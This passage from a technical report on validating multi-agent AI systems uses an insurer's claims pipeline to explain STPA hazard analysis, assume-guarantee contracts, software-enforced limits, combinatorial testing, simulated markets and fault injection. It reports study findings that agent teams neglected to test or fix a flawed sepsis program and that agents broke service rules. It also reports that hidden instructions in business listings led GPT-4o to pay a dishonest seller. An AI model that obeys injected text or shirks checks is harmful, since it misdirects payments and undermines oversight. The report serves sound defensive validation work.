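| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. This is weak reassurance, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

The follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer models have not solved the problem. It compared one programming agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part, and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating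 only the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 costs $1,445 on average.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1. On the news task, which measured how much misinformation the program recommended, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A validator could not have predicted these results from how a model behaves alone, or even from how a team of its copies behaves on another task.

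Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though a Claude model labelled them and may have made mistakes. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Combining a written safety specification with one programmer who had authority over the whole program came closest to restoring the single agent's results.

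### Whether any part is at fault

Engineers and researchers often call all these failures emergent. Darius and colleagues reserve the word for behaviour that nobody can deduce from the components. That definition is too strict for a validator because it excludes the booksellers' spiral, which anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted. A more useful definition is behaviour that arises from interaction and that no part shows when tested alone. The validator can then check whether any part broke its own specification, given the inputs it received.

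If one part violated a reasonable specification, and correcting it would have prevented the failure, the system has amplified an ordinary fault. In the grocery example, the intake agent left out a fact it should have reported, and the omission led the other agents to make a payment. If every part met a reasonable specification, the failure is emergent in the strict sense. The cause can be mundane, as when the intake and coverage agents used different tax conventions.

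When agents in the naming experiments could choose any letter of the alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already overwhelmingly preferred, so the group amplified a bias that a simple test would have found. With the ten-letter list, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed a preference that the simple test had missed. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method borrowed from the physics of magnets to tell these cases apart. It separately estimates how strongly agents follow their neighbours and how strongly the underlying model favours one answer regardless of them.

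The book prices are harder to classify. Eisen noted that neither seller's program had a sanity check on its prices, and a reviewer could reasonably call that a defect in each program. But the omission looks like a mistake only after someone has thought of setting a maximum price. Once the insurer has seen repair prices climb this way, it can add a ceiling to the intake agent's specification, and the same behaviour would then count as that agent's fault.

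Whether a failure is ordinary or strictly emergent affects who can fix it. A unit can correct an ordinary fault in its own agent, but when a failure is strictly emergent, no unit has a defect to correct, so someone has to change the connection between agents, the incentives or the specifications. Because units may be tempted to call their own bugs emergent, investigators should look for an ordinary fault first.

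### Why back-testing fails when others react

Validators often test a new rule by applying it to past cases. This works well enough for the mortgage-default model but badly when the other side reacts. Let π₀ be the old rule, π₁ the new one, r(π) the way others respond to a rule, and g the resulting gain. Then

back-test result = E[g(π₁, r(π₀))],

result in use = E[g(π₁, r(π₁))].

An insurer's past claims record only how repair shops responded to its old rule. Suppose the shops' estimates averaged $3,000 last year, and the insurer considers having its intake agent offer 10% less than every estimate. The new rule saves an average of $300 a claim when applied to last year's claims. But if the shops' agents discover the rule and raise their estimates to $3,333, a 10% cut brings the price back to $3,000 and the insurer saves nothing.

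Testing on more old claims does not help, because they would contain the same mistake. The insurer can rerun old claims through its own intake agent, but it has no record of how the shops' agents would respond to a rule that is new to them.

Bichler and colleagues compared an agent's performance with that of the best fixed price against the rival's actual past prices. They caution that this comparison does not account for how the rival would have responded if the agent had charged different prices.

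A back-test can still catch programming errors, and it may give a fair estimate for the first few weeks, before the shops adapt. It should also be reasonably accurate for shops that get little of their business from the insurer, since they have little reason to change their prices. For the other shops, the insurer needs a test in which the shops can respond, either a simulated marketplace or a limited trial with real shops. Evidence from the German petrol stations suggests that such a trial may have to last a year or more and include several competing shops.

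## Specifying what the whole system must not do

A long trial with real repair shops would give the insurer thousands of payments to examine, but a validator could not pass or fail the system without a requirement that covers all of it. The insurer has only a specification for each of the five agents. In the grocery example, the payment agent met its specification, which did not forbid paying for a crash that the policy excludes.

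### From losses to hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives requirements from the harm an organisation wants to avoid. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide for engineers starting their first analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices and the ferries both worked as designed, but when the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

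An STPA analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. For the payment agent, two are enough:

- L-1: The insurer pays money it does not owe.
- L-2: A customer goes without money the insurer owes her.

Without L-2, a system that never paid anyone would look perfect.

Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

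- H-1: The system pays more on a claim than the policy and the facts support (leads to L-1).
- H-2: The system leaves a valid claim unpaid past the promised date (leads to L-2).

"The coverage agent misreads the policy" is one possible cause of H-1, so it does not belong on this list, where it would draw attention away from the other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is supposed to define that word. Analysts can turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so H-1 becomes "the system must not pay more on a claim than the policy and the facts support". They can add a second constraint for when the first one fails, such as "if the system overpays, someone must detect it and recover the money".

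### How the payment agent could cause them

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Finance sets the payment agent's limits, an adjuster approves payments above $5,000, and the payment agent instructs the bank, which confirms each payment. The diagram can reveal a flaw before any further analysis. The payment agent releases the money, but the only information it receives about a claim is the coverage agent's figure and the shop's bank details. Finance may never hear about an overpayment either, because a shop that is overpaid has little reason to complain.

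Analysts then take each control action, here "send payment", and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four categories.

| Category | Example for the payment agent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | It does not pay an approved claim | H-2 |
| Taking the action | It pays when the policy excludes the loss, or when an earlier payment has settled the bill | H-1 |
| Acting too early, too late or out of order | It pays before the fraud agent has scored the claim | H-1 |
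| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It keeps paying for a hire car after the shop has finished the repair | H-1 |

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". That claim covers only the categories, so analysts can still miss a situation in which a payment would be wrong. Each entry has to describe the real situation, not what the agent believes about it, because a mistaken belief is a cause and belongs in the last step.

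In that step, analysts write loss scenarios explaining how each unsafe action could happen. The payment agent might pay for an excluded loss because the intake agent left out the grocery delivery and the coverage agent assumed private use. It might pay a bill twice because the bank's confirmation got lost and it assumed the payment had failed. Or a repair shop's agent might split a $7,000 job into two invoices of $3,500. Every agent would have respected the $5,000 limit on a single payment, but no adjuster would see either invoice.

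The first two scenarios involve the same mistake, which Yang Song (2026) describes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* as treating missing evidence as a verified negative. For example, an agent might conclude that a facility has no capacity because its database timed out. In Song's method, an agent that lacks required evidence must either decline to decide or pass the case to a person, and it must name what is missing.

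From this analysis, the insurer could write three requirements for the whole system:

1. The system must not pay more than 1 in 200 of the claims that the policy excludes, as judged by an expert who has read the full claim file.
2. The system must not pay more than $5,000 in total on one claim, across all invoices and payees, without an adjuster's approval.
3. The system must not leave a claim without a payment or a refusal for more than ten working days, including any time spent waiting for an adjuster.

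The insurer has to choose the numbers, since STPA does not supply them. A validator can test all three constraints by planting excluded claims, adding up payments and comparing dates. None of them is defined in terms of a particular agent, so they still apply if the insurer merges two agents or changes vendor. The third also covers a backlog that no business unit would find in its own figures, which grows when several agents together refer more claims than the adjusters can check.

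### Contracts between agents

These requirements don't specify which agent must do what. Engineers who buy parts from many suppliers settle this with contracts. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes the aim of these contracts as letting suppliers design subsystems separately while guaranteeing that the parts will work together. Song applies the idea to agents and recommends writing the contract for the whole system first, then contracts wherever responsibility, evidence or permissions pass from one agent to another.

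An assume-guarantee contract has two parts. The assumption describes what a component may expect from its surroundings, and the guarantee describes what it must then deliver. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. It may assume that a policy service provides valid authorisation, and it must keep refunds within the authorised limit. Formally, if M is the set of ways the component can behave, A the behaviours in which the assumption holds and G those in which the guarantee holds, the component satisfies its contract when

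M ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā means "the assumption fails". An agent that receives bad input therefore keeps its contract whatever it does next. This is useful for assigning blame, but it does not protect the customer.

To show that two contracts fit together, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "whenever A holds, M ensures G", the notation used in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013). The assume-guarantee rule for a chain of two components is then:

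if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨R⟩ and ⟨R⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. For the claims system, the statements could be:

- A: The file contains the driver's account, the photographs and the shop's estimate.
- R: The summary correctly gives the vehicle's use as private, commercial or not stated, and gives the repair cost before tax and before the deductible.
- G: The coverage agent approves the claim only if the policy covers the stated use, and works out the amount owed as cost plus tax minus deductible.

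If the intake agent turns A into R and the coverage agent turns R into G, a complete file leads to a correct decision. In general, each agent's guarantee must imply what the next agent assumes. Checking this would also reveal the mismatch over sales tax before anyone runs a claim, because the intake agent's guarantee does not imply what the coverage agent's contract assumes.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a closely related rule is sound, meaning it never certifies a system that lacks the property. The rule is also complete, so whenever a system has the property, some assumption would prove it. But the proof of completeness uses the second component itself as the assumption, so there may be no assumption simple enough to be useful.

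A contract can also be too weak to help. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) models each agent's contract as a role with a list of required inputs and outputs, such as a review log. An intake agent could satisfy such a contract with a summary that omits the delivery, because the contract requires only that a summary exist.

Written assumptions also help when a company wants to reuse an agent in another system. PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) recommends checking each time that the assumptions still hold, which is much easier if they are written down.

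### Where the proof breaks

The chain rule does not work if two agents rely on each other. Suppose the coverage agent's contract assumes that the fraud agent has compared the claim with the driver's account, and the fraud agent's contract assumes that the coverage agent has done so. Both agents can then skip the comparison without breaking their contracts, because both assumptions would be false.

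Putting the steps in order removes the circular dependency. The fraud agent could be required to read the account without assuming anything about the coverage agent, which could then rely on the result. When two agents exchange messages repeatedly, each may rely only on what the other has already done, and someone has to show that the first step is sound without any such reliance. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses this ordering in time to justify proofs about components that depend on one another.

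Vague language also breaks the proof, but the break is harder to see. If the intake agent guarantees "all relevant details" and the coverage agent assumes "all relevant details", the contracts appear to match. But the intake agent may treat only the damage and its cause as relevant, while the coverage agent also needs to know how the driver was using the car. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, identifies this as a general difficulty with agents, whose goals, such as "escalate appropriately", often depend on context. It recommends combining limited contracts with evidence from test scenarios.

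Even a precise contract will not hold every time, because a language model can get R wrong. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore attach probabilities to contracts and combine them with the chain rule of probability:

P(R and G | A) = P(R | A) × P(G | A, R).

If the intake agent's summary satisfies R for 98% of complete files, and the coverage agent delivers G for 98% of the summaries that satisfy R, both agents succeed on about 96% of complete files.

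With only each agent's overall success rate pᵢ in use, the insurer can still calculate a worst case, however the failures are related:

P(all agents succeed) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ).

For five agents at 98%, the bound is 90%, just below the 90.4% given by assuming independence. Dependence therefore matters much less in a chain of reliable agents than among checks meant to back one another up. But the bound quickly becomes useless for weaker agents, and reaches zero for five agents that average 80%.

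*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption behind an earlier method for combining agent contracts. Over 18,000 simulated missions, when two copies of one small Mistral model worked in sequence and at least one failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. The paper proposes measuring how often agents fail together and calculating the worst case that fits those measurements. On one four-stage system, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%, which is probably still too low for a board to approve the system.

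### What software can guarantee

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to separate rules that a model can only try to follow from rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague.

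The first requirement from the analysis is that emails must not include private information without the user's permission. A model might follow this, but nobody can verify that it always will. Doshi and colleagues therefore replace it with a stricter rule that treats an event's details as private to the people attending it. Software outside the agent then blocks any email containing data its recipient is not allowed to see.

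They checked a formal model of this design with Alloy, a program that examines every possible run up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The check did not involve a working language model, and the protection depends on correct privacy labels, which the tools would have to supply.

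Most of the insurer's rules divide in the same way.

| Subject | What software can guarantee | What tests can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Vehicle use has one of three permitted values | The value matches what the driver wrote |
| Spending | The total on a claim stays within $5,000 without approval | The amount is what the policy owes |
| Order of work | A fraud score exists before payment | The score reflects the real risk |
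| Permissions | Only the payment agent can instruct the bank | The agent uses that power sensibly |
| Number of steps | Negotiation ends after ten offers | The agreed price is fair |
| Refusals | Every refusal includes a reason | The reason is clear and helpful |

The entries in the middle column hold only if the software is correct and no agent can bypass it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) makes a similar division by treating spending limits as prohibitions and quality thresholds as obligations.

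Song's sample contract requires an agent to follow safety rules in every repeated trial and quality rules in at least 95% of them. But an agent that passes 20 trials in a row could still fail up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. The insurer should therefore have software enforce any rule it can express as a limit, a format or an order of steps.

Software can fully enforce only one of the three system requirements, the $5,000 total. It can track the ten-day deadline exactly but cannot make adjusters work faster. Whether the system pays excluded claims depends on reading them correctly, so the insurer has to estimate from tests how often it pays them.

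### What researchers have tested

The most detailed evidence for enforced contracts comes from Xiao and colleagues. They translate rules into small programs that check each action against what the agent has done before. In one example, an agent needs approval before it can issue a refund of up to $42. If it has approval but tries to refund $50, the program blocks the refund before any money moves.

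One experiment compared four safeguards on customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel. The rules permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model checking each action | 24% | 98% |
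| Contracts enforced by software | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, agents that had the rules in their instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. Newer models may follow written rules better than either of these models did. The test also suited contracts unusually well, because the benchmark supplies its rules as structured conditions and numerical limits, whereas an insurance policy leaves much more to interpretation.

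In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed records of customer-service agents to check whether those that reached the right result had also followed the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the setting, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Most violations came from writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which the rules banned. When the researchers ignored that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. A validator who counts violations should therefore decide beforehand which ones matter.

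These experiments involve single agents. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work, and Bensalem and colleagues list it as an open problem. The mathematics for joining the intake and coverage agents' contracts is old and sound, but there is little evidence of how well it works with language models.

The published work on STPA shows mainly that it identifies plausible hazards in AI systems, which is different from showing that it prevents accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model, and found hazards including a model call that nobody logged, two documents attributed to different model versions, and governing rules that changed between runs. All of these could happen in the claims system, and the three requirements above cover none of them.

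*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) inverts one of its hazards to form the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. This is sensible, but a validator could not test it without a way to measure both the safeguards and the model's capabilities and autonomy.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They are not neutral, since they helped develop the method. However, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes STPA's cost as the main obstacle to using it.

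### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

A sceptic could object that no team can list everything that five language models and an unknown number of outside agents might do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA but acknowledges that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every hazard.

Analysts can forbid an outcome without foreseeing every way an agent might cause it. The $5,000 cap on total payments for a claim limits the damage from split invoices, repeated payments and tricks that no analyst has imagined, because the software only has to add up what the insurer has paid.

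Analysts still need an accurate picture of the system. If a repair shop's agent persuades the intake agent to open two claims for one crash, each claim can stay below $5,000 while the total exceeds it. The software would enforce the rule perfectly, but the analysts would have been wrong to assume that one crash always means one claim.

Xiao and colleagues measured such a gap when they replayed 5,435 records of agents breaking customer-service rules. Their contracts caught about 75% of the violations. Correcting the most influential fact that the software read from the records raised the share only to 75.4%. The researchers attribute the remaining misses to situations the contracts did not cover.

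Similarly, the three requirements for the claims system do not forbid the slow spiral in repair prices from the earlier example, because both hazards describe a single claim and the harm appears only across many claims. The insurer could add a hazard such as "the prices the system pays rise above those in the parts catalogue" and set a limit on the difference.

Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their list of hazards as they go. If analysts find a harmful action that fits none of the hazards, a hazard is probably missing. This helps only if someone thinks of the action. A person who has run a repair shop is more likely to think of prices rising gradually than a team made up only of the insurer's staff.

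## Testing the assembled system

Once the insurer has written requirements for the whole system, it can test whether the five agents meet them together. Defence engineers have tried to test systems of systems this way but have seldom managed to get every part into one test.

*Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues, 2010) draws on the experience of engineers in American military programmes and concludes that fully testing a system of systems before deployment is often unrealistic. Each constituent system has its own development schedule, so when one upgrade is ready for a joint test, the others may not be. An owner whose own tests have gone well does not want to delay an upgrade while the others catch up, and is even less willing to stop it if a joint test finds a problem. Assembling everything can also cost too much. In 2011 a working group of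 the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, similarly called testing the whole system after every change difficult and costly, "if not impossible".

Dahmann and colleagues recommend using tests to gather evidence about the largest risks. Before deployment, engineers concentrate on the issues most critical to the next upgrade and the places where a change could harm users. They combine live tests with simulations, the owners' test results and data from the system in use. They often follow a "mission thread", the sequence of steps that completes one task. For the insurer, a thread might run from a driver's first report of a collision to the final payment.

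Some programmes hold joint tests at regular intervals, and an upgrade that misses one waits for the next, perhaps three months later. This schedule works badly when several parts have to change together, because engineers may then need to test most of the system before they can deploy any of it. Users receive a statement of the system's capabilities and limitations instead of a simple pass. The insurer could tell its adjusters, for example, that testers had covered collision claims from approved shops but not claims that include a hire car.

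The insurer can test its whole system more easily than most of these programmes can, because it owns all five agents and can assemble them whenever it likes. But the agents can combine in more ways than it can test thoroughly.

### How many combinations and how many runs

Suppose the insurer keeps three versions of each of its five agents: the current one, the previous one as a fallback, and a candidate replacement for the current one. The system then has 3⁵ = 243 possible configurations.

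Testers can reduce this number by covering every pair of versions instead of every full combination. The five agents form 10 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions, which makes 90 pairs of versions. Each configuration contains 10 of them, and a well-chosen set of 11 configurations contains all 90.

The number of runs for each configuration depends on how rare a failure the insurer wants to rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

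p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. Running all 243 configurations 300 times would take 72,900 runs, while the 11 chosen configurations would take 3,300. If each simulated claim cost $2 in model fees, the bill would fall from $145,800 to $6,600.

Each of the 11 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them at once, the insurer would need about 540 runs for each, or 5,900 in total. The runs also have to be independent. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same case, so running 30 claims ten times each does not give 300 independent runs.

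Testing every pair of versions can miss failures that need three particular versions. There are 270 combinations of three versions, and 11 configurations can include at most 110 of them. Suppose that, in the grocery example, a new intake agent omits the delivery, a new coverage agent assumes private use, and a new fraud agent no longer reads the driver's own account. The insurer wrongly pays the claim only when all three changes are present, because the older version of any one of these agents would prevent the mistake. Pairwise testing also doesn't vary the kinds of claim, the order of messages, what agents remember or how the shops behave.

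Since the insurer will run only one or two configurations at a time, it makes sense to test those more heavily than the rest. Thirty runs of each of the 11 configurations will usually expose a clash that spoils one claim in ten. The configuration that the insurer intends to use needs many more runs, because the system requirements say it may pay no more than 1 in 200 excluded claims. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600 excluded claims if the system pays none of them, or about 950 if it pays one.

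### Six stages before full use

Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that testing before deployment cannot by itself justify confidence in a system of agents. They recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic but isolated tests, then to a pilot, and then to full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm and tests the assumptions made in the previous one. If two stages give conflicting results, testers should find out why before going further.

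For the claims system, the work before full deployment could have six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | Past claims with known answers, plus malformed messages | Each agent's errors, judged against the full claim file | An agent exceeds the error limit in its contract |
| Pairs | One agent's real output, passed to the next | Facts that disappear or change meaning | The second agent does clearly worse than it did alone |
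| Full simulation | Whole claims, simulated shops and a fake bank | Breaches of the system requirements | The upper bound on a failure rate exceeds its limit |
| Fault injection | The same claims, with messages cut, altered, delayed or repeated | Whether the system notices and recovers | A fault causes a wrong payment and no alarm |
| Shadow running | Live claims, with every outgoing action blocked | Disagreements with human adjusters | Results differ from the simulation and nobody can explain why |
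| Limited release | A small share of live claims, with real payments | Wrong payments, delays and changes in repair prices | A breach of a requirement, or losses above a preset sum |

Reid and colleagues use five kinds of validity to judge the value of a test result. A test has content validity if it covers the relevant cases, such as claims that the policy excludes. It has criterion validity if its score predicts a known outcome, such as the errors that auditors later find. It has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to. Counting polite replies between the intake agent and a shop's agent, for instance, would be a poor measure of whether they agreed a fair price. A test has external validity if its result holds outside the test. Consequential validity concerns what happens if people rely on a test that turns out to be wrong. The insurer might tolerate a doubtful test of how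 clearly letters are written, but not a doubtful test of the limit on payments.

Testing each agent alone takes little effort and removes plain defects that would otherwise complicate every later stage. Testing agents in pairs then shows what happens at a handoff. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, gives an example of a fault that pair tests can catch. One component correctly extracts the requirements for a clinical trial, and another correctly retrieves hospitals' past recruitment figures. The handoff omits each hospital's current capacity, so the system ranks the hospitals misleadingly. The final ranking may look plausible, so Burugupalli and colleagues want validators to examine the whole sequence of steps over repeated runs as well as the answer.

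When testing agents in pairs, the insurer needs to cover only the pairs that exchange messages. Testers also have to run whole claims through the system, because a pair test can miss a mistake that does no harm until a third agent acts on it.

### Simulating the other side of the deal

A full simulation of the claims system needs repair shops that answer questions, make offers and try to earn money. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Microsoft, built a comparable market in which agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with live music, so the customer's agent would search for restaurants, message their agents, receive proposals and pay for one. Because the researchers generated all the data, they knew the best possible purchase for every customer.

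They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value to the customer of getting everything requested, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, buying the right one for $9 scores 20 − 9 = 11, while paying $9 at a restaurant without live music scores −9.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible total score when given the three best-matching businesses. Agents scored lower when they had to search for themselves, and lower still when the search returned more results. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

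The agents also favoured whichever proposal arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 choosing among building contractors it was only about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). In such a market, a business gains more by replying quickly than by offering a better price. A tester who showed an agent one proposal at a time would not have found this bias.

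The insurer can look for the same bias by sending its intake agent three equivalent estimates in random order. An unbiased agent should accept the estimate in each position about a third of the time. Testers can then make the last estimate cheaper and see whether the agent waits for it. They can also include dishonest shops, like the businesses in the marketplace that put fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. These tactics hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business.

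These models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A more lasting limitation is that no agent learned from earlier deals, so the simulation could not have produced the slow rise in repair prices that two adaptive agents can cause. The insurer's simulated shops need to remember which estimates the intake agent accepted and have enough rounds to use that knowledge.

### Damaging messages on purpose

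In fault injection, testers deliberately damage part of a system to see how the rest copes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They intercepted messages before the receiving agent read them, then deleted, delayed, shortened or altered them, or replaced them with old ones. They used three arrangements of agents and 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They matched each damaged run with one in which the message passed through the same software unchanged.

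About 80% of the 15,882 runs with a fault ended in failure. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the message carrying the evidence never arrived. An agent that receives nothing has to stop or ask, while one that receives an incomplete summary can carry on. This may help explain why Cemri and colleagues so rarely identified withheld information when they examined failed tasks.

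The arrangement of the agents strongly affected how often damaged runs succeeded. In two arrangements, evidence could reach the deciding agent by only one route, and about 3% of damaged runs succeeded. The third added a direct route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the one that made the decision, and 53% succeeded. Almost all of the improvement came in runs where the fault was in the final handoff of evidence, because the second route still carried an undamaged copy. When the fault affected both routes, the extra one did not help.

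Agents could sometimes recover from a missing observation by looking again. Of 110 website-administration runs that lost an observation partway through, 82 received a later one, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later observation failed.

These figures show what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. The overall failure rate includes tasks that the agents would have failed even without a fault. It also includes some runs that reached the right answer but counted as failures because the required evidence had not arrived. None of the three models was among the most capable available. The comparison between arrangements is still useful because all of them were tested with the same tasks, models and faults. It adds to the case for giving the insurer's final check the original claim file.

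Testers at the insurer can run each claim twice, once normally and once with a fault, and calculate

damage rate = (claims right without the fault but wrong with it) / (claims right without the fault).

Suppose the system handles 190 of 200 claims correctly. When testers remove the vehicle-use field from every summary, the system gets 57 of those 190 claims wrong, a damage rate of 30%. Testers should also confirm that each fault reached its target. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their targets because the run had already ended.

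Which faults do the most harm depends on the type of task. With the extra route in place, altered content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping tasks but only 3.1% of software tasks. Missing content caused failure in 53% of shopping tasks and 100% of software tasks. The insurer should therefore test with faults drawn from its own process, such as a missing exclusion, a repeated invoice, a repair estimate from the wrong claim or a late fraud score.

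A better model may not help much. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, switching to the arrangement with the extra route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued less than 5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) damaged the responses agents received from their tools, and their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two related models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. Neither study shows how the strongest current models would perform.

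Software for these tests already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, or sends or receives a message. It marks each fault in the trace so testers can follow the effects. Testers also have to decide in advance how the system should respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs faults with expected responses. For example, if an agent responds too slowly, the orchestrator should retry and then escalate, and if a message breaks the agreed format, the receiver should return an error. Some of the other expected responses rely on a second agent noticing a false statement, so testers need to measure how often that agent notices.

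### From shadow running to real payments

In shadow running, the agents process live claims alongside human adjusters, and software blocks all the agents' payments and messages. This shows how the agents handle the current mix of claims, including those with blurred photographs and half-finished forms. When an agent and an adjuster disagree, an expert should read the full file, because the adjuster may be wrong. Experts should also read some of the claims on which agents and adjusters agree.

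Shadow running cannot test the negotiation. The intake agent can read a shop's first estimate, but if software blocks the agent's reply, the shop has nothing to answer. The insurer therefore cannot learn how real shops react until the limited release.

Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, and that this can hide coordination failures. If an adjuster reviews every payment during the limited release and corrects six, the insurer should count six failures, even though every customer received the right amount.

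A limited release also produces evidence slowly. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and gives the agents 2% of them, it collects 300 claims in 15 working days. But if only one claim in 50 involves an exclusion, collecting the 600 such claims it needs would take 1,500 working days, or about six years. Most of the evidence about rare failures therefore has to come from simulation.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and real use, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. If the system pays 0.2% of excluded claims in simulation and the factor is 3, the insurer should expect 0.6% in real use, which is over its limit of 0.5%. Reid and colleagues give no formula for choosing the factor, but the insurer can make a rough estimate from the limited release. If wrong repair amounts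 occur on 1% of simulated claims and 2.5% of real ones, the factor for that error is 2.5, which is also a reasonable first guess for rarer errors.

When the simulation produces no failures, the insurer should apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate. Three hundred runs without a failure put that bound at about 1%, so a factor of 3 supports only a claim that the rate is below 3%.

### What researchers have and have not tested

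Mirto and colleagues' review of 262 papers shows how much published work a validator can build on. It identifies five mismatches between what simple component testing assumes and how agents behave, and all five appear in the claims system.

| Mismatch | What simple testing assumes | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | The coverage agent asks about vehicle use in one run and guesses in the next |
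| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, plus a limited set of joint tests, support a judgement on the whole | A fact disappears between two agents that both passed |
| Specification | Testers can state every requirement exactly | "Refer doubtful claims" leaves open which claims are doubtful |
| Environment | A controlled setting can stand in for the real one | Repair shops change their prices in response to the system |
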